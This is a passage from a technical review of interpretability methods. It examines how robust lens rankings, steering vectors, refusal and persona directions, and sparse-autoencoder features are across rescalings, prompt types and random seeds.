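so the word scores don't change and there is nothing to refit. The Jacobian matrix becomes *GJG*⁻¹. A saved Jacobian lens will fail on the rewritten model until someone converts or recomputes it, after which it gives the old scores. The same applies to the matrix and constant of a tuned lens.

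The result changes if we allow an extra invertible map *D* at one layer and adjust the later weights to compensate. The logit lens then gives *U* norm(*Dh*) rather than *U* norm(*h*), and it has no adjustable part to correct for *D*. A recomputed Jacobian lens uses *JD*⁻¹, and *JD*⁻¹*Dh* = *Jh*, so its scores don't change. Retraining a tuned lens can absorb *D* in the same way, though a penalty on its weights could alter the result. Logit lens rankings are therefore facts about a model only under a stricter standard of equivalence that excludes maps like *D*, while rankings from a refitted lens can also meet the looser standard that allows them.

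Mazaheri considers a milder change, which multiplies each layer's residual stream by its own positive factor. An ordinary transformer would need an extra multiplier on its residual connections to allow this. The final normalisation removes the factor, so word rankings stay the same, but the size of *J* changes. Mazaheri therefore makes no claims that depend on the size of *J*.

Even with the lens fixed, the way of scoring a word's rank can change the conclusion. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in different languages and measured how high the name of the language ranked at each layer, comparing prompts that required the model to use the language's identity with prompts that did not. The difference between the two sets of prompts peaked at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank.

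In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, moving from rank 25 to rank 1 raises the percentile by only 0.0001, while moving from rank 25,000 to rank 2,500 raises it by 0.09. On the logarithmic scale, these improvements are 1.4 and 1. Both scales put any two ranks in the same order, but which layer has the larger average improvement can depend on the scale. In Stevens's terms, a rank is an ordinal measurement, for which medians are meaningful but means are not. The claim that the effect peaks at layer 26 therefore fails when the scale changes, even though every word keeps its rank.

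## Steering vectors: different directions with similar effects

Steering changes an activation, while probes and lenses only read it, so steering seems to test a direction more directly. If adding a vector makes a model's text more polite, the vector affects something in the network. But many other directions would often have the same effect, so this result isn't enough to treat the vector as the model's own direction for politeness, as many researchers do.

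### What the outputs leave undetermined

Suppose we add *cv* to an activation, where *v* is the steering vector and *c* its strength. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) with respect to that activation. For small *c*, the logits change by about *cJv*. If a vector *n* satisfies *Jn* = 0, it belongs to the null space of *J*, and

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*,

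so to first order *v* + *n* steers exactly as *v* does.

Two vectors with the same effect can point in different directions. Suppose an activation has three entries, one logit is the sum of the first and second, and another is the sum of the first and third. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises both logits by 1. Adding (0, 1, 1) does too, although it is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0). The difference between them, (1, −1, −1), is in the null space of the map from activations to logits.

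*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) defines two steering vectors as observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt at every strength. A steering vector is identifiable if only its multiples are equivalent to it, since adjusting the strength can offset the scaling.

Equivalent steering vectors remain equivalent under every invertible change of basis, because *J* changes to compensate and *Jv* stays the same. Perpendicular vectors may not stay perpendicular, so knowing that a vector is perpendicular to *v* doesn't help us determine whether it is in the null space of *J*.

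In GPT-2, the direction with the same value in every entry meets the definition exactly. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding this direction to the residual stream doesn't change the output, whatever the prompt or the strength. Llama and Qwen models have no such direction built in, because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Lengthening their activations just before the final normalisation has no effect on the next token, but this means adding a multiple of the activation itself, so the direction differs from prompt to prompt.

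Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that equivalent vectors exist to first order whenever *J* has a null space. But a fixed vector must be in the null space for every prompt to have no first-order effect on any of them. The two argue that testing more prompts won't distinguish equivalent vectors if the outputs always depend on the same few directions, but they don't measure whether this happens. Wang and colleagues found that many changes to an activation hardly affect the next word. A very small effect can still matter, though, when someone adds a large multiple of the vector.

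The linear approximation also gets worse as steering gets stronger, because its error grows with the square of the strength. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) follows earlier work in adding vectors about 15 percent as long as the activation. With much stronger steering, one version of its correction became less effective, which the paper attributes to nonlinear effects. The null-space argument is therefore a reasonable guide at moderate strengths, but it doesn't prove that two vectors will behave alike in practice.

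Most steering studies compare a single score, such as a classifier's rating of politeness, rather than the full set of logits. If *g* is the gradient of that score, steering changes the score by about *c*(*g·v*), and adding any vector perpendicular to *g* to *v* leaves this estimate unchanged. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, these perpendicular vectors span 4,095 dimensions, even if the null space of *J* contains only zero.

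A random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with *g*, so if *v* has a cosine of 0.3, it changes the score about 19 times as much as a random vector of the same length. Many mutually perpendicular vectors can also steer equally well. Their squared cosines with *g* add up to at most 1, so 100 of them could each have a cosine of 0.1. Each would need three times the strength of *v* to match its first-order effect.

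### A test with perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means *v* from 50 pairs of prompts. They generated text for 100 other prompts, once with *v* and once with *v* plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Classifiers then rated how strongly the text showed the trait.

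They compared the ratings using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average *d* was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 outputs from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the extra vectors had little or no detectable effect.

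This is weaker evidence of a null space than it seems. The random vectors had length one, while *v* kept whatever length the averaging gave it. If *v* had length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector would produce a vector whose cosine similarity with *v* is 0.995. And as the gradient argument shows, a random vector should hardly change one score even if it changes the output in many other ways.

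A second experiment shows that adding the perpendicular vector does change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the next-token logits moved, this time making the perpendicular vector as long as *v*. For formality in Qwen, steering with *v* moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, the second distance was 85 to 105 percent of the first in Qwen and 54 to 84 percent in Llama. These perpendicular vectors are therefore not in the null space, and steering with *v* is not observationally equivalent to steering with *v* plus a perpendicular vector.

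The paper draws the opposite conclusion because adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits 27 to 53 percent less than replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length. But replacing *v* removes *v*'s effect as well as adding the random vector's, so the gap would appear even if the model had no null space. If the two effects are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance of √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9 for formality in Qwen, close to the measured 57.8.

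The paper also doesn't measure the size of the null space. It reports that 86 to 94 percent of the dimensions are inert, based on how many directions the activations vary along over 200 prompts. Two hundred activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as inert regardless of how the model used them. (The paper's own formula gives 98.6 percent for Llama's middle layer, where the paper reports 94.) Pushing the model along directions in which activations rarely vary may still affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between how much activations vary along a direction and how much that direction affects the outputs.

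They also compared *v* with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, but the ratings of the steered texts differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations, and by less than 0.2 in eight of the combinations. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, the ratings differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

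Two vectors with no effect would also pass this test. The paper states that its vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but it shows this only in plots of ratings against steering strength. Its effect-size tables compare steered conditions with each other, not with the unsteered model.

The principal components give a reason to suspect weak effects. A principal component has no natural sign, so the procedure could as easily return −*p* as *p*, and to first order the two have opposite effects. If the components steered strongly, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way and differed greatly from *v* in their effect, but none did. The chance that ten arbitrary signs would all turn out right is 1 in 1,024, so unless the researchers chose the signs to fit, both kinds of vector probably had small effects on these ratings.

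In a test with new topics and genres, the effects of steering with *v* and with *v* plus a perpendicular vector differed by up to about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' ratings. But *d* is divided by the standard deviation, so more variance should make it smaller for the same difference between averages.

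*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports each method's average gain over the unsteered model and how much that gain varies when researchers refit the method on different training examples. It tested 23 methods on 50 concepts (20 for one method), with five training subsets per concept. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the gain from Spherical Steering varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.043, but averaged only 0.0009, compared with 0.785 for asking for the concept in the prompt. A comparison of two Spherical Steering vectors would have found them equivalent without showing that the method barely improved on the unsteered model.

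### Vectors that differ and still steer

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provide better evidence because they compared steering with no steering. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers.

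They produced these differences with seven types of prompt. For one type, they added the matching or non-matching answer to the question and took the activation at that answer. Another omits the answer and begins with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. A third begins with five worked examples, and the other four combine these elements. They then measured how much each vector raised the logit of the matching answer relative to the other answer, using the same plain questions for all seven types.

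Averaged over the datasets, all seven types of vector moved the model towards the matching answer, and none was clearly better than the rest. But the cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They were highest, between 0.61 and 0.86, among three types that included the answer along with instructions, examples or both. Part of the difference in direction comes from token position, because the model's computation when it is about to choose an answer differs from its computation when it has just read one.

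Sampling error can't explain cosines this low. Braun and colleagues trained the vectors in the main comparison on 250 examples, and when they drew new samples of 200 to 500 examples for one prompt type, the resulting vectors had cosines above 0.99 with each other. With only 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same prompt type varied enough to obscure the differences between prompt types.

A steering vector can be this reproducible even if the examples behind it disagree. Suppose the individual differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of *r* with one another. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, vectors averaged from two separate samples of *n* differences then have a cosine of about

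*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *r* = 0.3 and *n* = 250, the split-half cosine is 0.99, but a typical individual difference has a cosine of only √0.3 = 0.55 with the average. A split-half cosine near 1 shows that we know the average well, but the average may still not describe most examples.

Refusal directions show the same contrast between sampling error and a change of question. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction as Gemma-2-9B-it's average activation on harmful requests it refused minus its average on harmless requests it answered. They did this once with about 20,000 requests, then 100 times with 32 of each kind. The small-sample directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the large-sample direction, and the lowest was 0.90.

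They then replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the original large-sample direction. Both contrasts compare refusals with answers, but only the original also compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Much of the original direction may therefore reflect harmfulness rather than refusal.

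Noise in the estimates is far too small to explain this low cosine. In a separate split-half analysis, repeated estimates had an average cosine of 0.92 for the original contrast and 0.77 for the one with harmless requests. If both contrasts shared the same true direction, the cosine between their estimates would be about 0.84, but the measured average was again about 0.10.

Joad and colleagues also computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech or asking for missing information. Directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, while directions computed from repeated samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. The second range is somewhat inflated because some samples were drawn from small pools and so overlapped. For example, the hate-speech pool contained 47 requests, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 17. But the gap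 between the two ranges is too wide for this overlap to explain.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors for the trait "evil" from text in different styles. A persona vector is the difference between mean activations with and without a character trait. They had OLMo-3-7B, an open model without chat training, continue three kinds of text about a character: a dialogue, a story, and a description followed by a hypothetical situation. They then averaged activations separately over the continuations that a judge model rated as clearly evil and those it rated as clearly not evil.

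The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5. All three raised the judge's rating of evil, which was 1.6 out of 100 without steering. The average gain was 12.8 points for the description vector, 12.2 for the story vector and 9.9 for the dialogue vector. Each vector also raised the rating on the other styles of text, although the dialogue vector's 3.7-point gain on stories was not statistically significant. Random and shuffled vectors served as controls. The three vectors therefore differ in direction but have real effects of similar size.

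The ranking of the three vectors is much less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another judge model, the dialogue vector moved from last place to first, with an average rating of 21.0 compared with 15.9 and 15.3 for the others. The new judge also selected the texts for extraction, but this barely changed the vectors, which had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 with the old ones. On another model, Apertus-8B, the description and story vectors were practically tied at 18.4 and 18.5. All three styles still gave a vector that steers after both changes, but descriptions didn't consistently give the best one.

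Vectors that scored similarly on one rating also led the model to write different kinds of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model sort the evil continuations by motive. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector, but the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism, while the description vector produced more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt.

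Persona vectors from early in training can also steer the finished chat model, even though they point in a different direction from later ones. The earliest vectors that the researchers could extract, after about 0.2 percent of OLMo's pretraining, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and generally steered less strongly than later vectors. This fits the gradient argument, in which a vector needs only some component along *g* to have an effect.

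### Whether steerability depends on the dataset or the model

If the direction varies this much, claims about how behaviours relate to each other might be more stable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made an early claim of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions like those Braun and colleagues later used. For each dataset, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and plotted the average logit advantage of the answer matching the behaviour. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line.

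The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The correlation fell to 0.586 when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model.

A rank correlation supports only part of this conclusion. Comparing the order of the datasets is right, because the slopes depend on the scale of each model's logits and the length of its steering vectors. But the correlation can't show how much of the variation in steerability comes from the model. If every dataset were twice as steerable in one model as in the other, the correlation would be 1, even though the choice of model would matter a great deal. Two models are also too few to estimate how much of the variation comes from the model.

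Later work supports the idea that the dataset matters. In the one model they tested, Braun and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews further studies in which steering worked far better for some behaviours than for others.

In tests with more models and methods, the choice of model matters more. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) found that success on ordinary inputs depended heavily on both the method and the model. Some methods made large gains on particular combinations of model and task but failed on others. *Steering off Course* (2025) found three other techniques "extremely brittle across models and tasks". One of them, DoLa, compares predictions from different layers and adds no vector, so the result is less directly relevant to the vectors that Tan and colleagues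 studied.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across several architectures, steering tended to work better for concepts that were easier to decode with the model's unembedding matrix. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, small nonlinear probes could detect all five families of factual concepts tested, but the concepts could not yet be decoded with that matrix, and steering had no effect. These results suggest that steering vectors built from the same dataset can work at one layer and not at another, and that the suitable layer will vary between models.

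These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.769, because the same behaviours can be the easiest to steer in two models even when a given method shifts them by different amounts in each. The evidence for this shared ranking still comes mainly from two older models and one method.

### Average effects and single inputs

The average also doesn't show how often steering backfires. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, steering moved about a third of the samples away from the matching answer. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets and from 29 to 43 percent across prompt types. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that nearly half of the inputs moved the wrong way in several datasets.

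In some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the effects formed two clusters, one of them below zero. The vector reliably pushed one group of questions the wrong way, which random changes wouldn't do. A share of negative effects near 50 percent wouldn't show this by itself, because a vector with no consistent effect would also produce negative changes half the time.

The gradient argument explains how a vector can raise the average score while lowering the score on some inputs. Each input has its own gradient, but the average effect depends only on the average gradient. Suppose two prompts have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0). Steering with (1, 0) raises the score by 1 on both prompts. Steering with (1, 2) raises it by 3 on the first and lowers it by 1 on the second, so its average effect is also 1. Reporting only average effects would make the two vectors look equivalent,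 although their cosine is 0.45 and they have opposite effects on the second prompt.

Irrelevant features of the question explain some of the variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, so that the steering vector wouldn't just encode a letter. The vectors still worked better for one label, and the favoured label differed between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the effect also depended on whether the matching answer was "yes" or "no". These two features explained a large part of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Balancing the training examples removes such a feature from the average difference but doesn't make the model respond equally to both labels.

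When steering fails in open-ended text, it typically has no effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the "evil" vector from descriptions and tested it on descriptions. The rating rose by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 across answers. It started near zero, so it could hardly fall. If about 15 percent of answers rose by 74 points and the rest did not change, the average and standard deviation would be the same.

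Braun and colleagues found that datasets tend to have fewer reversals when the individual differences in training activations align more closely with the steering vector, and when the two classes lie farther apart along it, measured in standard deviations. Both properties also predict a larger average effect, and researchers can calculate them before steering.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding a single vector is too simple a way to steer behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one line. That would explain the scattered differences, but so would training questions that fail to isolate the behaviour, which Braun and colleagues also raise as a possibility. The correlations aren't enough to separate these explanations.

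Changing the form of an input can also undo steering. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, encoding prompts in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, preserved their content but weakened steering more consistently than any other change. Changing the role or template in the prompt helped steering in some models and hurt it in others.

The claim "adding this vector makes the model more likely to accept changes to its goals" can therefore be true on average over a set of questions even if it is false for many of them. The average claim is fairly robust for behaviours that steer well, since it held for all seven prompt types even though their vectors differed. Anyone relying on steering for individual answers needs to know what share of inputs shifted as intended, on the kinds of prompt the model will receive.

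## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can learn different features, whereas a difference of means computed from the same texts is always the same vector. Some researchers still hope to use SAEs to list all the features in a model. If such a list describes the model and not just one training run, a second run with a different seed should produce the same list.

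### Matching the features of two SAEs

SAE features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers compute the cosine between every decoder vector in one and every decoder vector in the other, then use these cosines to pair features.

The simplest method matches each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several features may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both have B1 as their nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. The algorithm gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers set a threshold,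 commonly 0.7, for counting a pair as the same feature.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, which is a loose standard for sameness but far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given vector. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching selected almost the same features. The threshold mattered more, because raising it made fewer features count as reproducible in every type of SAE they tested, although the order of the types from most to least reproducible stayed the same.

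The result also depends on whether the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active, have to match. Two SAEs can have similar decoder vectors for a feature but activate it on different inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment with known true features, 22 of which matched a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching entries never activated when the true feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

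*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder assignments both pair it with the same feature, with both cosines at least 0.7. This rule is stricter than most. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one common set-up, 48 percent of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7 percent passed the stricter rule.

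### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Under the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Larger SAEs also shared a smaller percentage of their features on Pythia, so the lower figure for Llama may be partly due to SAE size.

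The share of unmatched features falls slowly as more runs are compared. With two Pythia SAEs, 58 percent of features appeared in only one. With nine, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

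Sharing a seed can also make SAEs look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this explains some of the matches another group had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

The overlap in features across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. A standard ReLU SAE sets negative feature activations to zero, and its training penalises the sum of the rest (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets all others to zero. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2, using a different measure of reproducibility.

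### Stable and unstable features

An overlap of 42 percent could mean that the same 42 percent of features reappear in every run, or that every feature has a 42 percent chance of reappearing. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the feature's chance of reappearing, and called the feature stable if the estimate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

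Most features were either very likely or very unlikely to reappear. The paper gives two sets of results for this configuration, with 45 and 52 percent of features stable and 8 and 10 percent unstable. The average chance of reappearing was about 0.75, so a typical pair of these SAEs would share about 75 percent of their features. This is well above the 42 percent in Pythia, but the matching rule here is looser because it ignores encoders, and the model, site and dictionary size also differ.

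The table gives some of their results for different SAE types at the same layer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
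| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are much more reproducible but reconstruct the activations less accurately. However, an SAE can be more reproducible without being less accurate. The JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features, although it has 13 more active features per token.

Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied widely between models, never exceeding 4.2 percent in Gemma 2 2B but reaching 46.8 percent in one layer of Pythia 160M with the largest dictionary.

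To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features of one kind or the other from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured the effect on next-word prediction. Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable ones, but did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Stable features therefore account for most of what the SAE captures and the model uses.

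Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Given only the descriptions of 100 features, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable ones with 88 percent accuracy.

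Feature stability across seeds can also distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when description scores may not. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Recovering a plane without its axes

Two SAEs can disagree about individual features and still agree about the space that those features span. Imagine a plane with two perpendicular axes drawn on it. Turning the axes changes the coordinates of every point, but it is still the same plane. In algebra, let the columns of a matrix *A* be the two axes, each of length one. The matrix that projects any activation onto the plane is *AA*ᵀ. A rotation *R* of the axes within the plane replaces *A* with *AR*, and

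(*AR*)(*AR*)ᵀ = *ARR*ᵀ*A*ᵀ = *AA*ᵀ,

so the projection does not change.

Sparsity can determine which axes an SAE learns. If every point lies on one of two perpendicular lines, as (5, 0) and (0, 5) do, axes along those lines describe each point with one nonzero number. Axes at 45 degrees to the lines need two, so SAE training should favour the first pair. But if the points are spread evenly around a circle, every pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. The residual stream also lacks the kind of nonlinearity that favours the neuron axes in an MLP, so the pair the SAE learns can depend on its random starting weights.

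Even when the data contain distinct groups, the training objective may not lead the SAE to them. Shi and colleagues describe data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary with 1,000 entries achieved a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with one entry per cloud. Another random dictionary should do about as well, so the objective does little to favor the same 1,000 directions in every run.

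In more than two dimensions, two sets of features can span the same space and still have no matches at a cosine threshold of 0.7. In four dimensions, for example, the standard axes and the vectors (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½) both span the whole space, but every cosine between the two sets is ½ or −½.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Comparing equal numbers of unstable and stable features, they estimated that the unstable ones effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 620. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also captured nearly as much of the variation among a second SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own main directions did.

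Agreement on such a large subspace is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59 percent of a typical vector's squared length. A classifier trained to identify unstable features from their decoder vectors alone gives better evidence. It worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, which would be impossible if unstable features could point anywhere. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms, reached about 0.73 out of 1.

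To show how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time.

Rotating the axes within the plane doesn't fully explain that 25 percent. A direction in the plane lacks a match at 0.7 only if the other SAE has no direction within 46 degrees of it, and with four evenly spaced directions, one would always be that close. The SAEs must therefore have learned very few well-spread directions in the plane, or features that pointed partly out of it. The paper reports that the spaces spanned by these features were more similar across seeds than expected by chance, which suggests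 that the SAEs recovered the plane only approximately.

The data still contained the 20 original features. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the well-recovered features from selected data points and clustering what remained. This required knowing how many features to look for, and it did not improve the SAE's reconstruction. They present the artificial model as one mechanism that can produce unstable features and don't claim that it explains all unstable features in real models.

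A subspace can stay the same across random seeds even when the directions in it change, although claims about either are equally absolute. Whether a subspace or direction survives a change of seed depends on how precisely the data and the training objective determine it.

### What it costs to make SAEs agree

Reducing the number of equally good solutions to the training problem can increase agreement between seeds. Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. With three seeds, the share of "alive" features that met the strict rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. A feature counts as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors point in at least roughly similar directions.

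The penalty also left about 90 percent of the dictionary's features dead. In the configuration Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, 1,699 features stayed alive, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The percentage of features that were shared rose from 2 to 35, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size to check.

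They also report that steering with individual features succeeded 13.0 percent of the time with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. However, they excluded features for which the automatic method produced no valid description, which removed 115 of the 300 sampled features with the penalty and none without it. Counting the excluded features as failures lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0 percent, which is too close to 6.3 percent to show an improvement.

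Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the decoder vectors of SAEs from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two of four standard tests and slightly worse on the other two. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number was enough. The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible, so less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction.

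They also changed the metric from the usual squared error towards a whitened one, which reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse by the usual measure.

### Stable effects from unstable features

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, examined whether the effects of SAE features might reappear across seeds even if the features themselves don't. They used small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as the heat equation, and trained three SAEs with 512 features on each network's 128-unit last hidden layer. After one-to-one matching, decoder vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.353, and 1 to 2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.7. The nearest of 512 random directions to a given vector in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27, so the agreement was not far above chance.

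They then removed single features from the hidden layer and measured how widely the network's solution changed over space and time. On average, 80 percent of the change fell within 32 percent of the domain, compared with 59 percent of the domain when they removed principal components. Patil and colleagues conclude that this localisation is stable even though the features aren't, and that it is a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE.

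The paper's experiment doesn't show that localisation is stable across SAEs, because it measures localisation with only one of the three SAEs per network. The stability it reports is across retrained physics networks. The paper puts the standard deviation across these networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, calculated over concepts as well as seeds. Repeating the measurement with the other two SAEs would test stability across SAEs directly.

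It would be unsurprising if localisation survived a change of random seed. Features that matched a physical concept differed in localisation from randomly chosen features with similar activity by only 0.03 on average, so localisation may be a general property of sparse features. If so, it could reappear in every SAE without identifying any particular feature, just as many vectors can produce the same steering effect.

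### Why lists of top features change

Researchers can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so they often rank them by how well a language model can explain them. One model generates a description of a feature from passages that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict when the feature is active. The feature's score is the accuracy of these predictions. A ranking by score is a relational claim that depends only on the order of the scores, so it survives any strictly increasing transformation of them.

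van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such rankings survive a new sample of passages. They kept the SAE fixed and, for each feature, made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most. They did this for 239 features of an SAE on Pythia 160M and 159 features of one on Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. On three of their four scores, the top 10 and top 20 features from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists, or less. In Pythia, two random top-10 lists would share 0.4 features on average.

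van der Ben and colleagues warn that stable averages can hide this reshuffling. In Pythia, the average "detection" score, for telling passages that activate a feature from passages that don't, stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws. The warning doesn't apply to every score, because some averages moved a great deal. The average for "simulation", which tests predictions of how strongly a feature is active, ranged from −0.124 to 0.522.

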